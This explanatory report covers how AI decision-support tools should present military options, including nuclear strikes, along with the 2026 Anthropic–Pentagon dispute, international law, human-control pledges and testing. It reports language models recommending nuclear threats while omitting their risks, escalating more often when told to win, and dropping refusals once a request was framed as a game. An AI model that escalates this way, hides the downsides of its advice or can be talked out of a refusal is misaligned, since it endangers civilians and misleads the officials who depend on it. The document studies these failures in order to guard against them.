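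But software can vary only the assumptions it contains. To catch errors like the one at Minab, a list of assumptions should also include facts about the target and when someone last checked them.

### A separate tier, or no ranking

Putting catastrophic options in a separate tier, outside the calculation, would stop them from changing the order of the others. The main screen would list the ordinary options, with a line noting that a nuclear option exists. The nuclear option would have its own page, without a score or rank.

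Post and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite layout. They want leaders to evaluate nuclear options alongside conventional ones and not responding, because a limited strike can seem good when compared only with a bigger one. A separate page listing three sizes of nuclear strike would create that comparison. It would also resemble the strikes-only version of Weiner's survey, in which fewer people declined to launch.

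The two ideas are compatible if the nuclear page repeats the non-nuclear options, including the option not to launch, and shows only the strike the leader asked about. But including a non-nuclear alternative does not guarantee restraint. The ground war was on the list throughout the Iran survey. Once both strikes were also listed, 208 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, while 59 who had first chosen a strike switched to the ground war.

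A tool could go further and leave all the options unranked. Experiments with pilots and product reviews support holding back early advice, though clinicians under time pressure did slightly better with recommendations. The drawback is that a president with ten minutes will probably ask an aide for a recommendation, and the aide's answer will rank the options with no stated criteria and perhaps no record.

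### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, proposes "evaluative AI" as an alternative to giving a single answer and justifying it. The software may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. The user picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over a particular rival.

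*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of diagnosing a mark on the skin. A conventional system diagnoses melanoma and explains why. An evaluative system drops the unlikely conditions, keeps several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and lists the findings that support or contradict each. A commander could use the same design to see the arguments for and against sending a convoy rather than striking the blockading ships.

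*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version built on "weight of evidence", which has a standard formula:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose fuel trucks gather at an enemy's bases before 60% of its attacks and in 20% of crises that end without an attack. The ratio of these rates is 3. The weight of the evidence is the logarithm of that ratio, which is positive, so the trucks count as evidence that an attack is coming. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts as evidence against an attack.

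In a controlled comparison, people who worked this way made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often than people who received recommendations. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often. That is probably a good trade for a catastrophic option, but a worse one for a warning the leader needs to act on.

The formula would be hard to use in a nuclear crisis because it needs frequencies from many similar cases, but the software could still list the evidence in words. Because the user decides what to examine, a commander set on one plan might look only at that plan. The initial filter could also remove a good option before anyone saw it. Evaluative AI demands more mental effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Exhausted officials in a crisis seem especially likely to prefer one.

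Another approach is to keep the ranking and use it to improve the commander's intuition. US Army guidance already lets a commander who is extremely short of time order the staff to develop just one plan, and that choice is often based on experience. Software could compare many plans against the terrain, weather and forces, and present its ranking as one more piece of evidence. It could also draw diagrams of how each plan would unfold, or warn commanders that they had gone too long without sleep.

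This approach suits decisions about convoys better than catastrophic options. People develop good intuition by practising where it is safe to fail and by learning why a plan worked, but no living commander has practised nuclear war outside an exercise. Commanders also tend to give a ranking more weight than other evidence if they see it first. The warning about sleep avoids both problems, although it requires personal health data that many officers would not want to share.

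### A written case against each option

Slovic and colleagues argue that structured dissent should be mandatory, both when staffs prepare nuclear plans and when a leader is choosing. The simplest way to show dissent on a screen is to give a short case against every option, in the same position and at about the same length. Alexander George's multiple advocacy, from 1972, had a similar aim but used advisers who really disagreed.

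A language model can write such a case in seconds, but if the same model drafted the plan, its objections may miss whatever the plan missed. It may also produce mild objections that make the plan look well examined. It would be better to give the job to a person, or at least a different model, with access to the original documents and no stake in the plan.

The case for restraint needs the same care. In a crisis described by Jensen and colleagues, China destroys half of the American arsenal. Gemini rejected inaction and both conventional options in a single sentence, because they "may fail to adequately communicate" how serious the threat was. It recommended a nuclear threat and gave a full sentence to its benefits, but didn't mention how it might go wrong. Requiring the tool to present a case against each option would at least make such an omission visible.

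### An option to wait

Weiner told Scientific American that she wants every nuclear briefing to include a no-launch option "with equal visual and audio support". In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic and colleagues propose two such options, "do not launch" and "pause and verify", on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. Weiner's survey supports this.

She sees "no harm" in the requirement, which is nearly right, but a badly written option to wait could do harm. "Do nothing" beside three detailed plans would work much like "surrender" in Kissinger's joke and make the strikes look reasonable. In the benchmark's menu, the threats and conventional attacks come with a purpose, such as to "dissuade" China, while the option not to escalate is described only by what the leader should avoid.

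A proper description of the option to wait would explain what happens in the meantime: who checks the warning, which forces move to safety, what message goes to the enemy and when the leader decides again. It would also state the downside. In Weiner and Kütt's simulation, waiting past the deadline means losing the land-based missiles, though a fair description would add that American submarines could still retaliate.

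Waiting may be the worst choice, for example if an island is running out of food. Its entry should make that clear by giving its own range of deaths and the case against waiting. Users would soon stop trusting a tool that always made waiting look safe.

### Warnings

For catastrophic options, the most useful warnings seem to be that nobody can undo the action, that the enemy might mistake it for something worse, and that no lawyer has cleared it. All three take little effort to add, so they are easy to overuse.

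Suppose one option in 1,000 carries a serious risk of nuclear escalation, and a tool detects 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 options it would flag about 51, and only one flag would be right. An officer who learned to ignore the flags would be correct 98% of the time. Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns about drug interactions, and doctors override most of its alerts. If the accounts are accurate, targeting staff also ignored alerts before the Minab strike.

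Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more of the dangerous options. Flagging only features that staff can check, such as whether an action is irreversible, avoids much of the problem because no forecast is needed.

A warning may not change what people do, even if they notice it. Riles reports that two-thirds of participants in the virtual-reality simulation launched despite being warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. The scenario offered no easy way to act on that warning. A flag would probably be more effective if it included a next step, such as contacting a named officer who can check the radar data.

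Designers would need to test flags for two side effects. First, a red border around a nuclear strike option makes it the most noticeable item on the screen, so a leader could keep returning to it. A plain-text warning in the same type as everything else would attract less attention. Second, when some options carry a legal warning, people may assume that a lawyer has approved the others. The display should therefore distinguish "cleared" from "not yet reviewed".

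### Deliberate friction

In March 1981, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who studied negotiation, proposed a way to make it personally harder for a president to launch nuclear weapons. The launch code would be in a capsule beside the heart of a volunteer, who would follow the president around carrying a butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer by hand. Fisher imagined the president saying, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die." *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints the passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

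Fisher was attacking the jargon of nuclear planning, which let a president approve "SIOP Plan One" without picturing a single death. His idea fits the later research on numbness well, because it replaces a statistic with one identifiable person. In the mid-1980s, the physicist Owen Chamberlain made the related suggestion that each superpower's 200 most important political and military figures should have a relative living in the other country, so that leaders would share the danger they imposed on everyone else.

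When Fisher described his idea to friends in the Pentagon, they were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that he "might never push the button." Task & Purpose reports that many commentators agree the idea would badly damage the credibility of American deterrence. An enemy who doubted that the president could kill the volunteer might also doubt that he would retaliate.

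This is a serious objection to Fisher's version, which would apply even after a nuclear attack on the United States. But people who raise it accept his point that a president who fully grasped one death might refuse to cause millions. Supporters of deterrence would have to explain why grasping that death would distort the president's judgement rather than improve it.

More practical proposals would involve more officials in the decision. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, the nuclear-security expert Bruce Blair describes one that would add the secretary of defense and the attorney general to the chain of command for any first use of nuclear weapons. The attorney general would have to certify that the order was lawful and proportional, and that no alternative could remove the threat. The proposal covers only first use, so it would not slow retaliation.

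*Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* opposes requiring approval from Congress or military lawyers. It argues that the extra complexity and delay would undermine deterrence, and prefers other forms of oversight. This argument is strongest when missiles are already in the air and much weaker for a planning tool, because extra steps would delay an analysis rather than a launch, and an enemy is unlikely to know about the delay.

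Post and colleagues asked military respondents to imagine a significant escalation against the United States, and 89% expected to feel high levels of anger, while 29% expected high levels of fear. Anger tends to make people underestimate risks and take more of them. The respondents were predicting their feelings about an imagined attack, but their answers suggest that a pause before deciding could help even when it brings no new information.

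The length of the delay should depend on how much time officials have to decide. Holding back a nuclear analysis for an hour would probably do little harm in a regional war that had lasted for weeks. If officials had only 15 minutes, the same rule would amount to a ban, and they would look for a way around it. A designer could set the delay as a share of the time available, but someone would have to estimate how much time there was.

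A second reviewer helps only if they can spot what the first one missed. If each reviewer overlooks one serious error in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If they read the same summary on the same screen, both could miss close to one in ten. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's opinion.

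### One menu, before and after

The blockaded island from the earlier example now has 40 days of food, and a staff's planning tool produces the menu below. The tool rates each option from 0 to 10 on its chance of success and on avoiding deaths, and weights these ratings 0.6 and 0.4. All the figures are invented.

| Rank | Option | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Deaths rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
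| 1 (recommended) | Strikes on the blockading ships | 74% | 900 | 6 | 6.84 |
| 2 | Nuclear strike on the enemy's naval base | 91% | 60,000 | 2 | 6.26 |
| 3 | Escorted convoy | 56% | 300 | 7 | 6.16 |
| 4 | Night airlift | 48% | 40 | 8 | 6.08 |

The nuclear strike is second on the list, just ahead of the convoy option, which would kill 300 people. The list has no option to wait, and the 900 deaths given for the recommended strikes don't include deaths from any wider war.

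The redesigned main page has no scores or ranks. It lists the options by name, in an order the software shuffles for each briefing. Everyone in the meeting sees the same order.

| Option | Chance of success | Most likely deaths | If it goes badly | Main case against | Can the leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorted convoy | 45–70% | 200–600 | 5,000, if the enemy attacks in force | Could start the battle it is meant to avoid | Ships can turn back until they meet the blockade |
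| Wait 14 days, verify and negotiate | Depends on talks | 0–50 | 8,000, if the enemy lands troops | Uses up 14 of the 40 days of food | Yes |
| Strikes on the blockading ships | 65–80% | 500–2,000 | 10 million, if the war turns nuclear; estimates run from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 | The enemy may see an attack on its nuclear forces | **No** |
| Night airlift | 40–55% | 20–100 | 500, if air defences improve | May not carry enough food | Flights can stop at any time |

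Below the table, one line states that a nuclear option exists and that only the leader or a named deputy can open it. Another gives the switching value, the chance of success above which the convoy outranks the strikes. On the old scoring, the two tie when 0.6s + 2.8 = 6.84, where s is the convoy's chance of success on the ten-point scale. That gives 6.73, or about 67%. Specialists put the convoy's chance at 45% to 70%, so it would rank first near the top of their range.

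Before the leader opens the nuclear page, a second official reads the underlying evidence. The page describes what the strike would do to the people around the base, lists the likely responses and repeats the four options above. It has no score.

| Change | Main support |
|---|---|
| A full option to wait | Test: Weiner's survey of the public, not yet published in full |
| A description of the harm as well as the toll | Test: surveys of the public |
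| No recommendation at the start | Tests with mixed results: pilots, clinicians and word puzzles |
| Evidence for and against each option | Test of evaluative AI, but not on military plans |
| No score for the nuclear strike | Arithmetic of rank reversal |
| A separate page for the nuclear strike | Argument, and the comparison effect could count for or against it |
| Ranges, bad cases and both ends of an estimate | Argument |
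| The switching value | Arithmetic, with argument that leaders would use it |
| A mark on the one irreversible option | Argument |
| A second official and a limited right to ask | Argument |

The new page takes longer to read than the old one. Staff who have only minutes could cut the written cases and the switching value first, and keep the option to wait, the bad cases and the mark on the strikes.

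## Who sets the limits on these tools, and what oversight has been proposed?

Several organisations decide what a planning tool can show a commander, and most of them do so long before a crisis. One company trains the language model and writes the terms for its use, and another often builds the planning tool around it. The armed force adds its own rules, and legislatures and treaties set legal limits. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over how much say the model's maker should have.

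### Five places to block an option

| Level | Who controls it | How it could keep a nuclear strike off a menu | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's maker | The model declines to propose one | The wording of a prompt can get round it |
| Terms of use | The maker, through a contract | The customer promises not to ask for one | Somebody has to notice a breach |
| Tool settings | The integrator, which builds the tool around the model | The tool deletes such plans, or gives the model no order that would carry one out | Users may not know the setting exists |
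| Military rules | Commanders and defence ministries | Staff may not use the tool for nuclear planning | The people who made the rules can lift them |
| Law | Legislatures and the parties to treaties | Lawyers reject unlawful plans | The US government regards some nuclear strikes as lawful |

Training models to refuse certain requests is unreliable, since several models in Touchent's tests stopped refusing once the question was presented as a game. Terms of use don't block requests and only give the maker grounds to complain or withdraw if it learns of a breach, which may never happen on a classified network.

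The integrator's settings are more reliable because they can apply to anything the model writes. COA-GPT, for example, permits only two orders, so it would block a nuclear launch even if the model's training allowed one. A buyer can also test and change a setting like this. But the people who choose the settings may work for a contractor, and a commander may never hear of their choices.

An option has to pass every level, so the strictest level determines what the commander sees. Each extra level also removes some legitimate options. If four levels each wrongly reject 2% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, the commander loses about 8%. An officer looking at a short list can't tell whether the model refused to offer a missing option, a setting removed it or nobody thought of it.

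### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused, but OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

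Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, according to statements quoted by Built In. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label that keeps a product out of the Pentagon's systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

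Neither prohibition covered menus of options. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) likewise gives the two disputed areas as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A tool that drafts five plans, one of them nuclear, and leaves the choice to a general involves neither, so the prohibitions would not have kept a nuclear strike off the general's list even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The dispute matters for menus because it tests whether a company can keep any limit that its government customer rejects.

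Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, gave the department's reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic would not permit all lawful uses and could "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt the software would keep working when the military needed it. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

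Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It said that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude, that the Pentagon had not given the notice the law requires, and that the government was retaliating against the company for its public statements on AI safety.

Two courts reached different results under different statutes. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's label on Anthropic. DW reports that she said the government was free to stop using the company's products but seemed to be punishing it for its criticism. In August she set aside a designation the Pentagon had made under a procurement law. Fortune (2026) quotes her conclusion that officials had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

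On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. It was reviewing a separate designation under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, including the possibility that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might do this (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the company's motives made no difference. It answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term,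 not for its opinions.

Judge Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word refers to deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured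 the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's August ruling too.

The Pentagon has a good argument about reliability and accountability. A commander who plans an operation with a tool needs to know it will still work the next morning, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic's position is strongest where the maker knows something the buyer doesn't, such as that the model handles a particular lawful use badly.

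For catastrophic options, an "any lawful use" clause would remove the second level in the table. Training would remain as a limit, at least in theory, since a company could sign the clause and still train its model to decline nuclear planning. But the majority's reasoning might also apply to training. If a new version of a model stopped drafting nuclear options that the Pentagon wanted, officials could call that a denial of function, even if the maker had openly announced the change. The case did not raise that question. If a later court sided with the Pentagon on it, limits on the options these tools present to the American military would depend almost entirely on the military's own rules and on the law.

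### The duty to choose the less dangerous target

The rule of international law that applies most directly to a list of targets is Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When an attacker can choose between several military targets that offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians and their property least.

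Suppose a military staff wants to cut off fuel to the ships blockading an island. It could strike a depot beside a town, with 200 expected civilian deaths, or a pumping station in open country, with five. If either strike would stop the fuel for about a month, a commander bound by the rule must choose the pumping station. The rule is of little use if the tool lists only the depot, or if it sorts targets by flying time and leaves out civilian deaths. The rule also doesn't specify how close two advantages must be for it to apply. If the depot strike would stop the fuel for six weeks and the pumping station strike for four, the commander could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

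A tool could help by searching for less dangerous targets and showing any that would achieve, say, 80% of the top choice's effect. Military lawyers would have to set that percentage, and so define "similar", which the treaty leaves undefined.

The Protocol binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including Russia, China, Britain, France and North Korea. It does not bind the United States and Pakistan, which signed but never ratified it, or India and Israel, which have done neither. The Red Cross considers the rule part of customary law, which binds every state, but the US Army took the opposite view in 1991. When Britain and France ratified the Protocol, they declared that the rules it introduced apply only to conventional weapons. On their reading, those rules do not cover nuclear strikes, which would kill the most people.

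Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare comply with the law. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that decision-support systems need this review too. The systems are digital tools, not weapons, but they can be part of the means by which a state conducts war. States have no common method for these reviews, which makes the duty hard to enforce. A reviewer who accepted the argument could check whether a planning tool shows civilian risk at all, which is much easier than judging whether each of its recommendations is lawful.

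### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control of nuclear weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Its list does not include Israel or North Korea.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
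| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
| China | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) and take "ultimate responsibility" (2025) |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons will continue "at all times", whatever use it makes of AI (2022) |
| France | It will maintain human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions (2022, jointly with the United States and Britain) |
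| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

These policy statements are not backed by a treaty, and they differ in scope. The word "informing" in the American, British and French texts could cover a tool that drafts options. Congress used narrower language in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, declaring that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle concerns what happens after the president has chosen. India's statement covers decisions but not the advice behind them.

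Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The objection has merit, since the Arms Control Association reports that states have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put human control into practice. SIPRI (2025), a peace-research institute in Stockholm, also finds broad agreement that humans should keep control but different views of what that involves.

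The United States affirms "human control" of nuclear decisions but speaks of "human judgement" over conventional force (SIPRI, 2026), which is a looser commitment. A tool that proposed a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed state's forces would fall under this looser standard, even though such a strike could start a nuclear war.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the nearest thing to a worldwide rule. In it the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Its disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United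 States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to RSIS (2026).

Four of the governments in the table voted against a text that closely resembles their own promises. RSIS found this unsurprising and linked it to their reluctance to let others regulate their nuclear weapons. Voting for the resolution would not have bound them, since the General Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters.

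### A human in the loop can still get a machine's menu

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon system has a human "in the loop" if it needs an operator to select a target and authorise the attack. A system in which an officer picks the first of three targets on a screen meets this definition, even if software rejected hundreds of others. If one of the DASH tools that produced about 300 solutions per problem showed a commander only its best three, it would discard 99% of the options before the commander chose.

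Human approval can also become a formality. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an Israeli whistleblower who worked with Lavender, a system used to nominate people as targets in Gaza. The whistleblower described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Israel's military has disputed press accounts of how it used the system. If the whistleblower's account is accurate, a rule requiring only human approval would have made no difference.

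The same thing could happen higher up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who used to run Project Maven, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know AI had any part in the advice. He saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but he considered indirect influence all but certain. For example, a language model could summarise the intelligence, another tool could pick out missile launchers in satellite images, and a staff officer could use both outputs in an option paper without mentioning either tool.

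American policy requires a president to choose every strike personally, but it does not prevent software from shortening the list of options first. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told senators that his headquarters would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

### Testing before purchase

Proposals for closing this gap cover how armed forces buy, use and later review these tools. Armed forces disclose little about these practices, so it is often unclear whether a particular force already follows a given proposal.

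Before signing a contract, a defence ministry could give the tool a set of invented planning orders, each with its own restraints, and run every order many times. Testers would count how many draft plans were catastrophic and how many broke a restraint. They would need to test the finished product, because the integrator's prompt and settings can change what the underlying model proposes. They would also need to include orders that require success, because GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons in a game it had to win than when it gave advice.

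A few clean runs would prove little. If a tool proposes no nuclear strikes in n runs, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, at

3 / n

If a tool completes 100 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes around 3,000 runs without a failure. Running software 3,000 times is inexpensive, so cost is a weak reason to skip the test. A harder problem is that the result applies only to crises like the ones the testers invented.

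If the tool also ranks plans, testers should enter them in different orders. Four plans can be entered in 24 orders, so running each order five times takes 120 runs. If the order of entry changes which plan ranks first, the tool shouldn't name a winner.

Testers would have to repeat all this whenever the maker updated the model. The appeals court's remark about amber applies here, because an armed force that wants the newest version also gets any changes from its latest training. Nadibaidze and colleagues want testing to continue as long as a system is in use, and warn that some faults, such as biased data, may have no technical fix.

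Jensen and colleagues repeated runs and shuffled the options in their benchmark, and the Air Force tried out companies' tools with crews in DASH. It is unclear whether any defence ministry requires repeated tests with shuffled options before buying a tool.

### Rules for commanders and operators

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision-support system. A commander could allow a tool to plan convoys but not strikes on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. This needs no new technology. But CSET also wants forces to be ready to change the software's settings as their tolerance for risk changes, and it warns that organisations may rely too heavily on these systems in extreme situations, when that tolerance is high. Forces could therefore remove a limit during a crisis, when it matters most. It would be safer to let any commander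 tighten the limits but require a higher authority to loosen them.

CSET also recommends that operators train on what a system can and cannot do, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination. Units would recertify regularly and share performance data with the specialists who test the system. Nadibaidze and colleagues would add training in the typical mistakes that people and machines make, separately and together. The experiment with West Point cadets provides only modest support for such training, because military education may not explain their better results. Most of this training would teach officers to question what is on the screen. An examiner could prepare them for omissions by removing the best option from a list and seeing who notices.

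The University of Southern Denmark researchers also want operators to have enough time to compare a system's output with other sources and to consider the legal, strategic and humanitarian effects of a decision. They think a general limit on targeting speed would be unrealistic but call for limits in particular settings, especially populated areas. The case for slowing down is at least as strong for any plan against a nuclear-armed state, unless missiles are already on their way.

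The Red Cross takes the general position that AI should support human decision-makers and not replace them. Few governments would object to that, and the seven nuclear commitments are much the same. Both would still allow software that shortens a general's list of options, because that also counts as support.

Shanahan wants national-security leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear courses of action. An option paper could do this in one line. But Shanahan recognises that AI-written material can enter planning through earlier documents that don't mention it. Staff would also soon stop reading the line if every paper carried it, so it would have to state what the AI did, for example "A language model drafted options 2 and 4" rather than "AI assisted with this document".

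It is unclear whether any armed force has adopted CSET's limits on use, its examinations or Shanahan's disclosure rule in this form.

### Incident records, logs and review

CSET proposes that each unit have a "responsible AI officer" who would document the system's flaws and its users' mistakes and report them to a higher authority. It models the proposal on the US armed services' existing programmes for reporting other mishaps. A good record might have answered some of the questions about the Minab school strike, such as whether the software displayed a warning and who saw it. It is unclear how far any service has extended mishap reporting to planning tools.

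An incident record can include errors that staff notice, such as a wrong target, but not a missing option that nobody noticed. To catch omissions, the tool would have to log every option it generated but did not show. Each entry would give the plan, its scores, the model version, the prompt, and the rule or person that removed it. A reviewer could then check whether the tool had dropped a plan to wait, or whether a discarded catastrophic option had changed the ranking of the others.

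Researchers have shown that detailed logging works on a small scale. COA-Bench reports a serious fault in its own program, which the researchers found because the program recorded settings, plans and scores separately. No comparable example from a working military system seems to be public.

Keeping logs creates two risks. A file of rejected nuclear plans would be extremely valuable to a spy, and its publication could cause a crisis. Officials might also stop asking useful questions if they knew a record would survive. A permanent log would have stopped Colin Powell from having the 1990 study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces destroyed. Sealing the files and letting only an inspector general or a few legislators open them would reduce both risks.

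A log also contains only what the model wrote, so it would not show whether training had taught the model never to propose a certain kind of plan. Reviewers could look for such gaps by giving the same order to a different model, or to a human staff, and comparing the lists.

Nadibaidze and colleagues want human oversight to include a review after each system's use. Armed forces routinely review operations, but reviewers of a tool's options would instead examine what the tool left out and why, whether the commander saw the reasons against the top option, and whether anyone asked for an alternative. They should draw a random sample that includes decisions with good results, because a commander can succeed despite a bad list of options. They can't wait for catastrophes to learn from, so they would depend on exercises, near misses and ordinary operations. It is unclear whether any armed force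 reviews AI-generated options this way.

Getting reviews published is a separate problem, as the Pentagon's delay in releasing its findings on Minab shows. An unpublished internal review can still improve a tool, but it can't show outsiders that the tool improved.

### International talks

In 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues complained that the UN's regulatory debates dealt with autonomous weapons and ignored decision-support systems. They called for wider discussions that could lead to binding rules, alongside practical standards developed by the systems' users. States have begun to hold these wider discussions. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and outside groups met in Geneva for three days in June 2026 to discuss military AI in general, the first such gathering under UN auspices. The General Assembly had arranged the meeting in resolution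 80/58, which the United States and Russia opposed in committee.

Binding rules are much further away. In 2021 the Red Cross urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. States have not done so. Their latest talks on such weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks but no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even a treaty on those terms would not cover software that only makes recommendations.

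Industry may get guidelines sooner. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a centre on AI and security in 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR is now consulting defence companies, software developers and investors on a framework for responsible behaviour. Its director, Robin Geiss, argues that companies' design decisions help determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. The guidelines will be voluntary, but they could ask integrators to tell buyers which options a tool will never show. No treaty or national policy described here requires that disclosure.
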